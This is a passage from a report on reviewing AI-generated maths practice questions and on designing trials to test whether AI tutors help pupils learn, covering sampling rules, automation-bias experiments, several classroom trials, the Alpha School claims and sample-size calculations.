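A teacher without five hours to spare can read a random sample. If a share f of the questions is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains no faulty question is (1 − f)ⁿ. The Campus AI audit found that 2.2% of exercises were incorrect. At that rate, a teacher who reads 30 questions has a 0.978³⁰, or about 51%, chance of seeing no faulty ones.

Reading the same 30 questions is much more likely to reveal common faults. If 13.5% of a generator's questions are less than good, the sample will contain about four of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is only 1.3%. A teacher can therefore find out in fifteen minutes that a generator writes confusing stories, but that isn't long enough to find out that it occasionally gives a wrong answer key.

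If a teacher finds no faults in a sample of questions, the fault rate is probably below three divided by the number of questions read, an approximation called the "rule of three". After 150 questions with no faults, the rate is probably below 3/150, or 2%, because at a rate of 2% a sample of that size would have no faults only about 5% of the time. The last column of the table shows the limit if the teacher notices only half of the faults.

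| Questions read, no faults found | Time at 30 seconds each | Likely upper limit on the fault rate | Limit if the reader notices half the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 minutes | 10% | 20% |
| 150 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 2% | 4% |
| 300 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1% | 2% |
| 600 | 5 hours | 0.5% | 1% |

If one of the 150 questions is faulty, the 2% limit rises to about 3%. The limit applies only to questions from the same model and prompt, so the count starts again if the supplier changes either.

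### What a teacher adds, and what it costs

The best argument for review is that even a correct question may not suit the class. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), an interview study, describes a teacher who generated a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI to write tests, but checked them against the book. Another teacher warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a colleague without a good grasp of the subject would pass that content on to pupils.

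Teachers also reject content that a check of the mathematics would miss. In their study of seven teachers and ChatGPT, Walkington and colleagues report that one story tracked a person's weight, and that a teacher asked for a different celebrity "with no PR issues".

This work takes time, and much of it is invisible. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (Mishra, 2025) summarises interviews with 57 secondary teachers in Sweden and Australia who had all used AI tools and felt confident with them. They still checked, adjusted, rejected and rewrote what the tools produced. Aniefuna, who reported on the ChatGPT study, worries that the effort will make some teachers give up, according to EdSurge.

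Review can also prevent questions from being fully tailored to each student. Walkington and colleagues hoped each teacher would write four versions of every problem, to suit four interests, but soon saw that even this was "untenable". At four minutes per problem, one new version of a ten-problem assignment takes 40 minutes and four versions take 160.

One compromise is for pupils to name their own interests and the teacher to review what the AI writes. Another is for the teacher to give the AI instructions and examples without reading every result. Walkington and colleagues also point out that teachers may learn about their pupils' interests while adapting problems, and would lose this if the AI did all the work. Their study did not measure whether the pupils learned more as a result.

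### How often reviewers agree, and what they miss

Two teachers labelled the same 37 exercises in the Campus AI audit. They agreed that 26 (70%) were good, and at least one of them found a problem with each of the other 11. Their kappa was 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a second reader would object to some of the questions that a single reader approves.

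Some of this disagreement is reasonable. Nadia's teacher and a colleague may both be right about whether a question is confusing, because that depends on which pupils they have in mind. But if they disagree about whether 2/3 + 1/4 is 11/12, they can settle it by working out the sum.

A harder problem is that reviewers may approve faulty questions without noticing. In the closest test to this situation, Kim, Park and Joung (2025), in *Exploring the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Math Education*, asked student teachers to check problems that ChatGPT had written. The student teachers were very good at recognising sound problems but struggled to find and correct the errors in faulty ones. A reviewer who approved everything would also score well on sound problems, so a high score on them is weak evidence of a reviewer's ability. *ChatGPT as a tool for posing of mathematical problems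 by prospective teachers* also found that student teachers had difficulty identifying ChatGPT's errors.

Practising teachers presumably do better, but the evidence is thin. Kwon and Ko (2024), in *Secondary mathematics teachers’ experiences of using ChatGPT to design probability and statistics*, gave 22 Korean teachers 10 to 15 minutes to write a test question with ChatGPT. In the 19 conversations the researchers could read, only one teacher pointed out an error. The teachers were probably more careful than this suggests, because some reported problems only in a survey afterwards. One complained of inaccurate statements in a question about two friends who flip coins "at the same time", although one flips first. The paper does not report how many conversations contained an error, and the model, GPT-3.5, is now very old.

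### Trusting the machine too much

Education Week (2025) warns teachers about "automation bias", the tendency to trust suggestions from automated systems too much. Several experiments have measured this bias by planting mistakes.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. In some rounds, participants also saw a verdict from GPT-4, and the researchers chose the cases so that this verdict was wrong in four out of every 20. On the cases GPT-4 got wrong, the tutors were wrong 52% of the time without its verdict, 66% with it, and 75% when the verdict came with written reasons. The reasons increased the tutors' average time per case from about six seconds to ten, but did not significantly improve accuracy across all participants.

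The tutors also ignored good advice from the AI. Its verdicts were right 80% of the time, but tutors who saw them without reasons were right only 70% of the time, almost the same as without AI. So telling reviewers to be more suspicious is not enough, because they may reject more sound questions without catching more faulty ones.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on marking. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the score and the other half that an AI had, then asked all of them for their own mark.

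When the work deserved 8, the teachers' marks were still about 1.4 points from the fair score on average if they thought a colleague had marked it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the distance from the fair score was 22% larger with the AI label. When the work deserved 2, the label made no significant difference. The bias was clearest among younger teachers and those who were confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

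Under either label, the teachers removed on average only about half of a three-point error, even though they had a list showing that four of the five answers were correct. The error that remained matters more here than the label. The teachers were answering a short survey with little at stake, and some may have had their own ideas about how to grade. The result is still worrying for question review, because a wrong answer key usually marks Tom's correct work as wrong, as the harsh score did with these pupils' work.

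Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so these figures do not predict how often teachers would miss a wrong answer key.

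Teachers can also trust their own judgement too much. *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* reports that when medical teachers disagreed with an AI about the Bloom level of a question, they were right only 29.4% of the time. The figure is low partly because anyone who disagrees with a source that is usually right will usually be wrong. But it is still a good reason to get a third opinion on such labels before overruling the AI.

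None of the experiments on over-trust used practice questions. A teacher can solve a practice question herself, which she cannot do with praise or a mammogram. If the review screen hides the answer key and the explanation until she has entered her own answer, the AI's answer cannot influence hers.

### The Turkish teacher trial

These experiments all tested single judgements. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested what happens to pupils when their teachers have an AI tool for preparing material. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that the ten-week trial took place in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey in spring 2025. It covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. The researchers randomly chose which teachers would receive a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum,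 while the rest taught as usual. Teachers used the assistant mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

Students whose teachers had the assistant rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important, and their motivation was 0.11 SD lower. Their average results on externally run exams did not change. Among students of lower-performing teachers, however, exam results fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD, according to *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner's commentary on the full paper. Students of stronger teachers showed no reliable sign of harm.

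Sungu suspects the explanation is that stronger teachers treated the AI's work as a first draft and weaker teachers used it unchanged. But the researchers did not examine the materials or observe any lessons, so nobody knows how much the teachers changed or whether the materials contained errors. Kirschner notes that the typical conversation contained only two prompts from the teacher, but teachers could have rewritten the results afterwards in another program.

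Other explanations are possible. The researchers classed teachers as lower-performing if their students had lower marks before the trial, so AI-written material may have suited weaker students less well, regardless of who taught them. Many students also scored near the top of the exams, according to Kirschner, which could have hidden changes in the stronger classes. The control teachers were free to use other AI tools, so the trial compared one assistant with whatever teachers chose.

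The trial therefore does not show that more review would have prevented the harm. But it is evidence against assuming that generated material must be safe because it goes through a qualified teacher before reaching pupils. A school that gives teachers a question generator should check results separately for its less experienced teachers' classes, because an average across all classes could hide a loss there.

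### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

A British trial with much closer supervision had a better outcome. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools over seven weeks. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training in teaching. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the Eedi platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a prewritten hint about their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervising tutor approved, edited or replaced every message LearnLM drafted before the student saw it.

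| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most interesting because it shows how students did on a new topic without help. The supervised AI's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is promising but uncertain, with a 95% range from −1.4 to 12.4. The team puts the chance that the supervised AI was really better at 93.6%. Both organisations were testing their own products. No group chatted with LearnLM unsupervised, so the trial cannot show how much the supervision contributed.

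Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, close to the 78% of problems that teachers accepted unedited in the Persona Problem Builder study. The tutors' edits were mostly about the student, not the mathematics. Of these edits, 44.3% changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood and wanted to move on, and 19.5% changed the tone. The smallest edits nearly always removed or replaced an emoji.

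The team reports five factual errors in the 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. However, the tutors searched for errors only among the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the search would have missed any mistake in a message that a tutor approved unchanged. The 0.1% is therefore a minimum, and it leaves out any errors the tutors missed, which are needed to judge whether the supervision worked.

Some of this applies to practice questions. The trial shows that experienced teachers can closely supervise an AI while pupils are using it, and that they often add knowledge of the pupil. Most tutors said the most useful feature was being able to support several students at once, though the trial did not measure how many they could manage.

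The approval rate for LearnLM's messages does not carry over to generated questions. LearnLM was replying to questions that experts had written, and its prompt included the correct answer and an explanation of the student's misconception. A question generator has to produce the question, the answer and the explanation itself. A supervising tutor who is already following the conversation can judge a one-line message quickly, but has to solve a new question to check it. The tutor can also correct a bad message in the next one, whereas a wrong answer key marks Tom's correct answer wrong and lowers his estimate. In a shared bank, it does the same to every pupil who gets the question right.

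### A review routine

These results suggest that a teacher should spend her time on a random sample, and that somebody should test how well she reads it. For a new bank of several hundred questions, a mathematics department could do the following:

1. Run the automatic checks on every question. A teacher repairs or discards those that fail.
2. Read 30 questions, chosen at random from each skill and format (15 minutes). If the same fault appears twice, change the prompt or template and generate the questions again, then start a new sample.
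3. Read another 120 (one hour). If none of the 150 has a wrong key, the rate of wrong keys is probably below 2%. If one does, search the bank for others like it before releasing anything.
4. Test the reviewer. A colleague hides ten questions with known faults among the 150 (five extra minutes). If the reviewer finds only half of them, the limit is nearer 4% than 2%.
5. Ask a second teacher to read 30 of the same questions without seeing the first teacher's verdicts (15 minutes). Solve any question whose key they disagree about, and leave disagreements about wording to the class teacher.
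6. After release, spend ten minutes a week on pupils' reports and on questions with odd results, such as those where strong pupils often pick the same wrong option.

The reading before release takes a little over an hour and a half, whereas reading all the questions in a bank of 500 takes more than four hours. Ten planted faults give only a rough idea of how well a reviewer spots faults, but that is better than assuming she misses none. For an important test, or a bank that thousands of pupils will use for years, reading every question is worth the time. The department should also record who approved each question and when, which helps if the law requires human oversight.

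For each question, the reviewer can use this checklist, in this order:

- Solve the question with the key hidden, then compare the answers.
- Try to defend each wrong option as a pupil might.
- Check that the question gives all the information needed and that the situation is possible.
- Check that it needs only the stated skill, and uses the method and vocabulary in the class's textbook.
- Read the hints and feedback to make sure they agree with the key.
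- Think of the pupils who will get it, and whether the wording or the story would cause any of them trouble.

If the tutor writes questions on the spot, the teacher can still approve the specification for each skill, limit the tutor to skills where a program can calculate the correct answer, and read 30 of the previous day's questions every morning. This takes 15 minutes a day and covers 150 questions in a school week. Pupils will already have answered them, so the tutor must be able to re-mark their work when the teacher finds a fault. Even if all 150 questions are sound, the true fault rate could be just under 2%, or nearly 12 faulty questions a day for 30 pupils answering 20 questions each. A teacher who finds that too many can switch the tutor to an approved question bank and let it personalise only the choice and order of the questions.

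## Testing whether pupils learn more

Tom's teacher can confirm that a question is correct and suits her class, but she can't tell by reading it whether he will be better at adding fractions next month. To find out, someone has to compare pupils who use the tutor with similar pupils who do something else. What the result means depends on what the other pupils do, and people often confuse three kinds of comparison.

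| Comparison | What the other pupils do | What a gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Practice against no practice | Reread the chapter, or do nothing extra | Answering questions helps, whoever wrote them |
| Generated against human-written questions | Answer as many questions on the same skills, written by people | The LLM's questions are better to practise on |
| Personalised against common questions | Answer generated questions that are the same for the whole class | Fitting questions to each pupil helps |

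Suppose Nadia's class uses a personalised tutor for a term and finishes 0.3 standard deviations ahead of a class that had no extra practice. A weekly textbook worksheet might have produced the same gain, though the supplier may credit personalisation.

### Why the test has to come later, without AI

Practice scores are a poor guide to what pupils have learned. In research on retrieval practice, students who reread a passage scored higher after five minutes than students who practised recalling it, but lower after two days. AI help makes practice scores even less reliable, because a chatbot can supply the right answer while the pupil learns very little.

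Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. (This is a different trial from the one that gave Turkish teachers an AI assistant.) The pupils were in about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints, not answers. The rest practised without AI. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

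| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

A supplier's figures can mislead if they measure only how well pupils do in practice. Pupils who used GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did no better on the test than pupils who had practised alone. Asking the pupils would not have revealed this, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

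The pupils took the test in the same session as the practice, so the trial measured how well they did once the help was removed, but not what they remembered a month later. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers a much longer period, with up to 30 months of homework and exam scores for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In a June 2025 survey, the pupils reported when they had started using AI. The researchers compared how scores changed after pupils started using AI with how scores changed over the same months among pupils who never used it.

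After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. But scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Losses on the entrance exams grew over about two years, reaching 18% for college entrance and 24% for high-school entrance.

Most of the harm seems to come from copying. About 81% of the AI users finished their homework much faster than the fastest non-users, scored well on it and then did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

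These pupils chose whether to use AI, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial. A boy who is losing interest in school may start copying his homework and also stop revising, and this method would count the effects of both as effects of AI. The size of the loss is also hard to believe, because a 20% fall is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil into the bottom tenth. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging a pupil's marks across subjects shrinks the spread, and that the loss is about half as large by the more usual measure, but that is still very large. The direction of the effect agrees with the Turkish trial, but a school shouldn't use the 20% as a forecast.

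Both studies concern AI that gives pupils answers rather than setting them questions, so neither is evidence that AI-generated questions do harm. They are relevant here because many AI tutors put a chatbot beside the question, and a pupil at home can paste any question into another chatbot.

The test should also differ from the practice. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* describes a 2025 experiment at Harvard in which physics students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class. Greg Kestin, who led the experiment, warns that students who learn and take tests under similar conditions can develop "brittle knowledge", which they cannot apply elsewhere. If Nadia has only added fractions on the tutor's screen, in story problems with four answer options, her test should include some sums on paper without a story or answer options.

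### Practice against no practice

*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*, which listed twelve kinds of fault in LLM-written questions, also tested whether the good ones helped. The study covered two university data science courses with about 60 students in total. In week 6, the instructor stopped every 10 to 15 minutes to set multiple-choice questions that an LLM had written. In week 7, the students took a quiz on that material and scored 89% on average. They had lectures without questions in week 8 and averaged 73% on another quiz in week 9.

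The difference is about 1.1 SD, more than twice the average benefit of 0.5 SD in earlier research on retrieval practice. The study's design may explain much of the excess. Both courses had the practice first, and the two quizzes covered different material, so scores would have fallen anyway if week 8 was harder or if students were tired by the end of term. A better design would have given one course the practice in week 6 and the other in week 8. The results also come from only 31 quizzes after practice and 27 without it. Students took the quizzes anonymously, so the team couldn't compare each student's two scores.

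The instructor also picked out the good questions beforehand, so the result might not hold for a tutor that shows pupils everything it generates.

The paper cites one other study of this kind, by Yusof, which compared 64 education students who used ChatGPT for retrieval practice with 64 from earlier years who did not. Those who used it scored higher on the final exam, but the exam, the teaching and the students may all have changed between years.

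VitalSource's *Scaling the Doer Effect* summarises a larger study by the company's own researchers and California State Polytechnic University. The "doer effect" is the finding that students learn more from answering questions than from reading, six times as much according to VitalSource. More than 200 students took a cognitive psychology course in one of two semesters, with practice questions that a program generated from the textbook. Students in autumn 2022 could answer the questions at any time before the end of the semester, and 40.3% of attempts came too late to help with the relevant exam. Students in spring 2023 had to finish each chapter's questions before the exam on it. Late attempts fell to 6.8%, and average exam scores rose by nearly two percentage points, with larger gains among weaker students.

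In the spring semester, students who did more of the questions also had higher exam scores. But *Scaling the Doer Effect* uses a correlational analysis, and hard-working students tend to do more of everything, including practice. The two-point rise compares different students in different semesters. Both groups had the generated questions, so the rise is evidence about deadlines rather than the questions. A school can still use that finding, because setting a deadline costs nothing.

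Neither study would be convincing alone, but both fit the better experiments on retrieval practice.

### Generated against human-written questions

The most ambitious claim that generated questions teach as well as human-written ones comes from the app Campus AI. Beauchesne and colleagues estimated that its students needed a median of 7.22 practice opportunities to reach an 80% chance of answering correctly. They call this comparable to the figure of 6.54 that Koedinger, Carvalho, Liu and McLaughlin reported for expert-written systems.

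The estimate comes from a learning curve, which plots the share of correct answers against the number of questions a student has already tried on a skill. The model assumes that the log odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by the same amount with each question, which was 0.066 for Campus AI. The typical student started with a 71% chance of answering correctly, or log odds of 0.91. An 80% chance is log odds of 1.39, so reaching it takes (1.39 − 0.91) / 0.066, or about seven, questions.

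The number of questions students need to reach 80% depends on where they start as well as how fast they learn. Students gained roughly 2.5 percentage points per question in the expert-written systems and 1.3 at Campus AI. The totals are close only because Campus AI's students started nearer to 80%. At 2.5 points per question, a student who needs 6.54 questions must have started at about 64%. By Beauchesne and colleagues' estimate, a Campus AI student who started at 64% would need about 12.

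This doesn't prove that the generated questions taught half as well, nor do the similar totals show that they taught equally well, because the systems differed in their subjects, students and question formats. For example, a student can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question much more easily than the solution to an equation.

The study has other weaknesses as evidence of learning:

- It had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from lessons or from revising elsewhere.
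- It measured only answers inside the app, with no later test.
- The analysis left out skills that a student had practised fewer than five times. This removed about 80% of the answers and nearly half of the students, including many who gave up early.
- The app hardly used students' performance to choose the next question. It picked skills at random and favoured those with the least practice, so the result is not evidence for an adaptive order either.

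The curves show that students who kept practising improved from about 73% correct to 85% over 18 questions. Badly flawed questions would probably not have produced this steady rise.

Other studies compare only the quality or difficulty of the questions. Van Campenhout, Clark and Dittel (2025), in *AI-Generated Formative Practice and Feedback*, use millions of answers on VitalSource's platform to argue that generated questions perform about as well as human-written ones. Those answers don't measure what students know a month later. In a study by Witsken, Crk and Gultepe, which the data science paper cites, students couldn't tell which questions an LLM had written but scored almost 9% lower on them. The lower scores don't show whether students learned more or less, because harder questions may teach more or less than easier ones.

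*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment that compared learning among 274 participants who worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% without help. The gain was larger with ChatGPT's hints than with the human tutors', but the difference could easily be due to chance. "Equivalent" in the title is too strong, because an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference in either direction.

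The same kind of experiment could compare generated questions with human-written ones. A tutor could give each pupil generated questions on a randomly chosen half of the skills and human-written questions on the other half, then test the pupil on all the skills a month later. Each pupil would act as their own control.

### Personalised against common questions

The Taipei trial remains the best evidence on personalisation. Adapting the difficulty produced a gain of 0.15 SD, but the trial did not test questions written for individual pupils.

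*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) came a little closer to that. The study was a randomised trial in four English classes at a technical school in Verona, Italy, with 76 pupils who were mostly about 16 or 18 years old. For eight weeks, half the pupils in each class typed their answers to the teacher's homework into a website. The others did the homework in conversation with GPT-4, which had the teacher's exercise in its instructions and could give feedback or set further questions. All the pupils took a multiple-choice test before and after.

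Overall, the GPT-4 group gained 0.25 SD more than the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 0.60 SD among the younger pupils and zero among the older ones. This is plausibly because the younger pupils' homework was mostly grammar exercises with one right answer, much like the test, while the older pupils wrote about history and literature. But the result for the younger pupils is shaky, because Vanzo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.044 from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. The usual two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.09.

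GPT-4 usually stuck to the teacher's exercise and added questions only when a pupil asked for them or made a lot of mistakes. The trial is therefore mainly a test of immediate feedback, like the LearnLM and Eedi trial, and provides little evidence about generated questions. The younger pupils typed about twice as much in a chat as their classmates did in an ordinary assignment (a median of 114 words against 56). Once the analysis adjusted for words typed, having GPT-4 made no significant difference. As in Taipei, the benefit may have come from getting pupils to do more work.

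Of the 35 pupils who answered, 32 wanted to keep using the tutor, and the other three were about to leave school. Their enthusiasm matters to a teacher who struggles to get pupils to do homework at all, but it isn't evidence of learning, as the overconfident pupils in Turkey showed.

### The Alpha School case

Alpha School, a network of American private schools, has made the boldest claim for AI tutoring by promising that its pupils will learn twice as much as their peers. Pupils spend about two hours a day on academic work in TimeBack, a set of apps that the company markets as an AI tutor. Adults called guides motivate them but do not plan lessons or mark homework. Most campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year.

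*Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports internal data that The New York Times had published three weeks earlier. Only 42% of Alpha's pupils met the goal of learning twice as fast in both mathematics and reading. Up to grade 8, about half missed the goal in mathematics and about one in five missed it in reading. Weaker pupils did worse. Of the roughly one-fifth of Alpha's private-school pupils who started the year in the bottom half nationally in mathematics, 37% met the mathematics goal by winter.

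The two-hour figure is also in doubt. Guides and parents told Wired that pupils worked late into the night to meet their targets. In Houston, where two public schools are trying the software, the district's superintendent said pupils had spent more time on the apps than planned. If pupils learn more but also work longer, the comparison partly measures the effect of extra practice.

404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reports that Alpha's AI was generating faulty lesson plans, which sometimes did "more harm than good", according to internal documents. Emanuel Maiberg, the reporter, also found illogical multiple-choice questions, according to WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026). Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" in the report. A spokesperson later told Scientific American that Alpha's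 learning scientists spend their days looking for weaknesses in the model. These reports don't give the share of questions that were faulty, so we can't tell whether Alpha's error rate was higher than the 2.2% at Campus AI.

The measure behind "twice as fast" can give very large figures when a pupil's expected gain is small. *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers* (Piper, 2026) explains that Alpha compares each pupil's gain on MAP Growth, a widely used American test, with the expected gain. An average third-grader would typically gain 7 points in reading between autumn and winter, so a pupil who gains 14 has shown "2x growth". But a strong ninth-grade reader would typically gain only 0.23 points in a year, so a gain of two points, which is within the test's normal random variation, counts as almost nine times the expected growth. Averaging that pupil's result with that of a pupil who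 made the expected gain gives about five. One Alpha parent alleges that the company averages pupils' results in this way to reach its advertised "2.6x".

The 42% figure avoids this problem because it counts pupils instead of averaging multiples. It means the company is not keeping its promise to most pupils. Whether they learned less than they would have elsewhere is unclear, because there is no figure for how many similar pupils at other schools also doubled their expected growth. For the strong ninth-grade readers, the proportion would be nearly half. Their expected gain of 0.23 points is a median, so half of such pupils gain more than that, and almost as many gain more than 0.46.

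A better average wouldn't prove that the software works either. Alpha's pupils have parents who can pay the fees and want an unusual school. Meyer's *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* lists further filters, including a trial day, a parent interview and a requirement that the pupil be "coachable". Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP tests, told Scientific American that good results may reflect who attends the school. Alpha also offers pupils large prizes for doing well on the test, according to Piper, and most schools don't. Alpha School's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says* describes how the principal tried to answer critics by giving the test data to two chatbots and asking how the school compares with elite private schools. The data include no pupils who applied to Alpha and went elsewhere, so even a good statistical analysis couldn't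 separate the school's effect from the effect of who attends.

Even a fair comparison of schools wouldn't isolate the effect of the generated questions. In *The great Alpha debate*, Christodoulou (2026) notes that Alpha's schools were using Math Academy, another company's mathematics app. Alpha's pupils also work with different adults, spend their afternoons differently and receive different rewards from pupils at an ordinary school.

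Some evidence comes from Unbound Academy, a free online school in Arizona that opened in autumn 2025. It uses the same model but cannot choose its pupils in the same way. Meyer, who has links to the curriculum company Amplify, compared the school's first state test results with the targets in its application to open.

| Subject | Expected starting level | First-year target | Result | Arizona average |
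|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34% proficient | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 40% proficient | 65% | 28% | 42% |

These results are poor, but they don't prove that the model fails, because an online school may attract pupils who were already struggling. Meyer accepts that the pupils may have started well below the expected level. According to Jacobs, the school claims growth of 2.8 times the national average on the MAP test. Both figures could be correct if pupils started far behind, and neither shows what the same pupils would have learned in another school.

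Alpha's supporters also make a reasonable argument. Carl Hendrick, its chief learning scientist, told Scientific American that teaching quality varies enormously and good teaching is hard to spread, while a company can improve software for every classroom at once. In *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Krudy and Miller quote him on the hundreds of data points the system collects about each pupil. Piper calls the published multiples meaningless but still suspects that pupils who suit the program make real gains. More than 2,600 public-school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use Alpha's platform. If more schools in a district want the software than the district can supply, it could choose among them by lottery and compare results at the schools that got the software with results at those that didn't. Parents would learn far more from that comparison than from another growth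 report.

### Designing a school or district trial

Schools are buying AI tools quickly, often with little independent evidence about long-term learning, according to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*. A group of schools can produce some of that evidence if they decide on the details of the test before they start.

The comparison should match the decision the schools have to make. Schools that already own a good question bank need to know whether the new tutor beats it, so one group of pupils should use the tutor and another the bank. To find out why the tutor is better or worse, they need a third group whose pupils all get the generated questions in the same order. Comparing this group with the bank group shows whether the generated questions are better than the bank's, and comparing it with the full tutor group shows whether personalisation helps. All the groups should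 practise the same skills for the same time, with the same kind of feedback.

The program can randomly split each class into groups that get different questions, since pupils work on separate devices. The groups then have the same teacher and lessons. Some pupils will discuss their work with each other, as Vanzo and colleagues suspect theirs did, but a pupil gains little from hearing about a classmate's practice questions.

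The main outcome should be one test, taken on paper and without devices about four weeks after the last practice session. The test's writer should not have seen the generated questions, and its markers should not know which group each pupil was in. A standardised test is worth adding if pupils already take one, because older tutoring systems did much better on tests written by their evaluators than on standardised ones. The report can include practice scores and satisfaction, but they shouldn't decide the result.

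A term is a sensible minimum length for a trial. In the Chinese study, the full effect on monthly exams took six months to appear, and gains due to novelty can fade. A second test at the end of the year would show whether any gain lasts.

**Size.** Most school trials are too small. For two equal groups, the number of pupils needed in each is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) / d²

Here *d* is the smallest gain worth detecting, in SD, and *R²* is the share of the variation in final scores that earlier scores explain. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size *d*. For a gain of 0.15 SD, as in Taipei, and no earlier scores, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0225, or about 700 pupils per group. If earlier scores explain half the variation, about 350 are enough.

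| Smallest gain to detect (SD) | Pupils per group, no earlier scores | Pupils per group, earlier scores explain half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 785 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 350 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 125 |
| 0.50 | 63 | 32 |

A school with 240 pupils in a year group could put 120 in each group and, if it used their earlier scores, would have a good chance of detecting a gain as small as about 0.26 SD. Three such schools together could detect a gain of 0.15 SD. The Italian homework trial had fewer than 40 pupils per group, so without earlier scores it could reliably have detected only a gain of about 0.65 SD or more. Its overall result of 0.25 SD therefore doesn't show whether the tutor works.

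If 10% of pupils are likely to miss the final test, the schools should start with 390 per group to finish with 350. They should analyse the results of every pupil who takes the test, even those who hardly used the tutor, because leaving out the pupils who gave up would make almost any product look better.

The trial needs many more pupils if the schools assign whole classes instead of individual pupils, because pupils in the same class tend to have similar results. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the class size and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and a *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so each group needs about 1,190 pupils, or 48 classes. A district might accept the larger sample if the tutor changes how the teacher runs the lesson, but assigning whole classes is usually unnecessary for practice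 questions alone.

Measuring the effect on weaker pupils separately also requires a larger trial. If they make up a third of the year group, detecting a gain of 0.15 SD among them takes three times as many pupils in total as detecting the same gain across the whole year group. Researchers running a smaller trial can still report weaker pupils' results, with the margin of error.

Schools should look at that margin before deciding that a tutor has failed. With 350 pupils per group and reliable earlier scores, it is about 0.1 SD either way. If the tutor's group finishes 0.05 SD ahead, the real effect could be anything from a loss of 0.05 SD to a gain of 0.15 SD. A large benefit would be unlikely, and the schools could weigh a possible small one against the tutor's price and the time teachers spend on review.

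## Legal duties and safety standards for schools and suppliers

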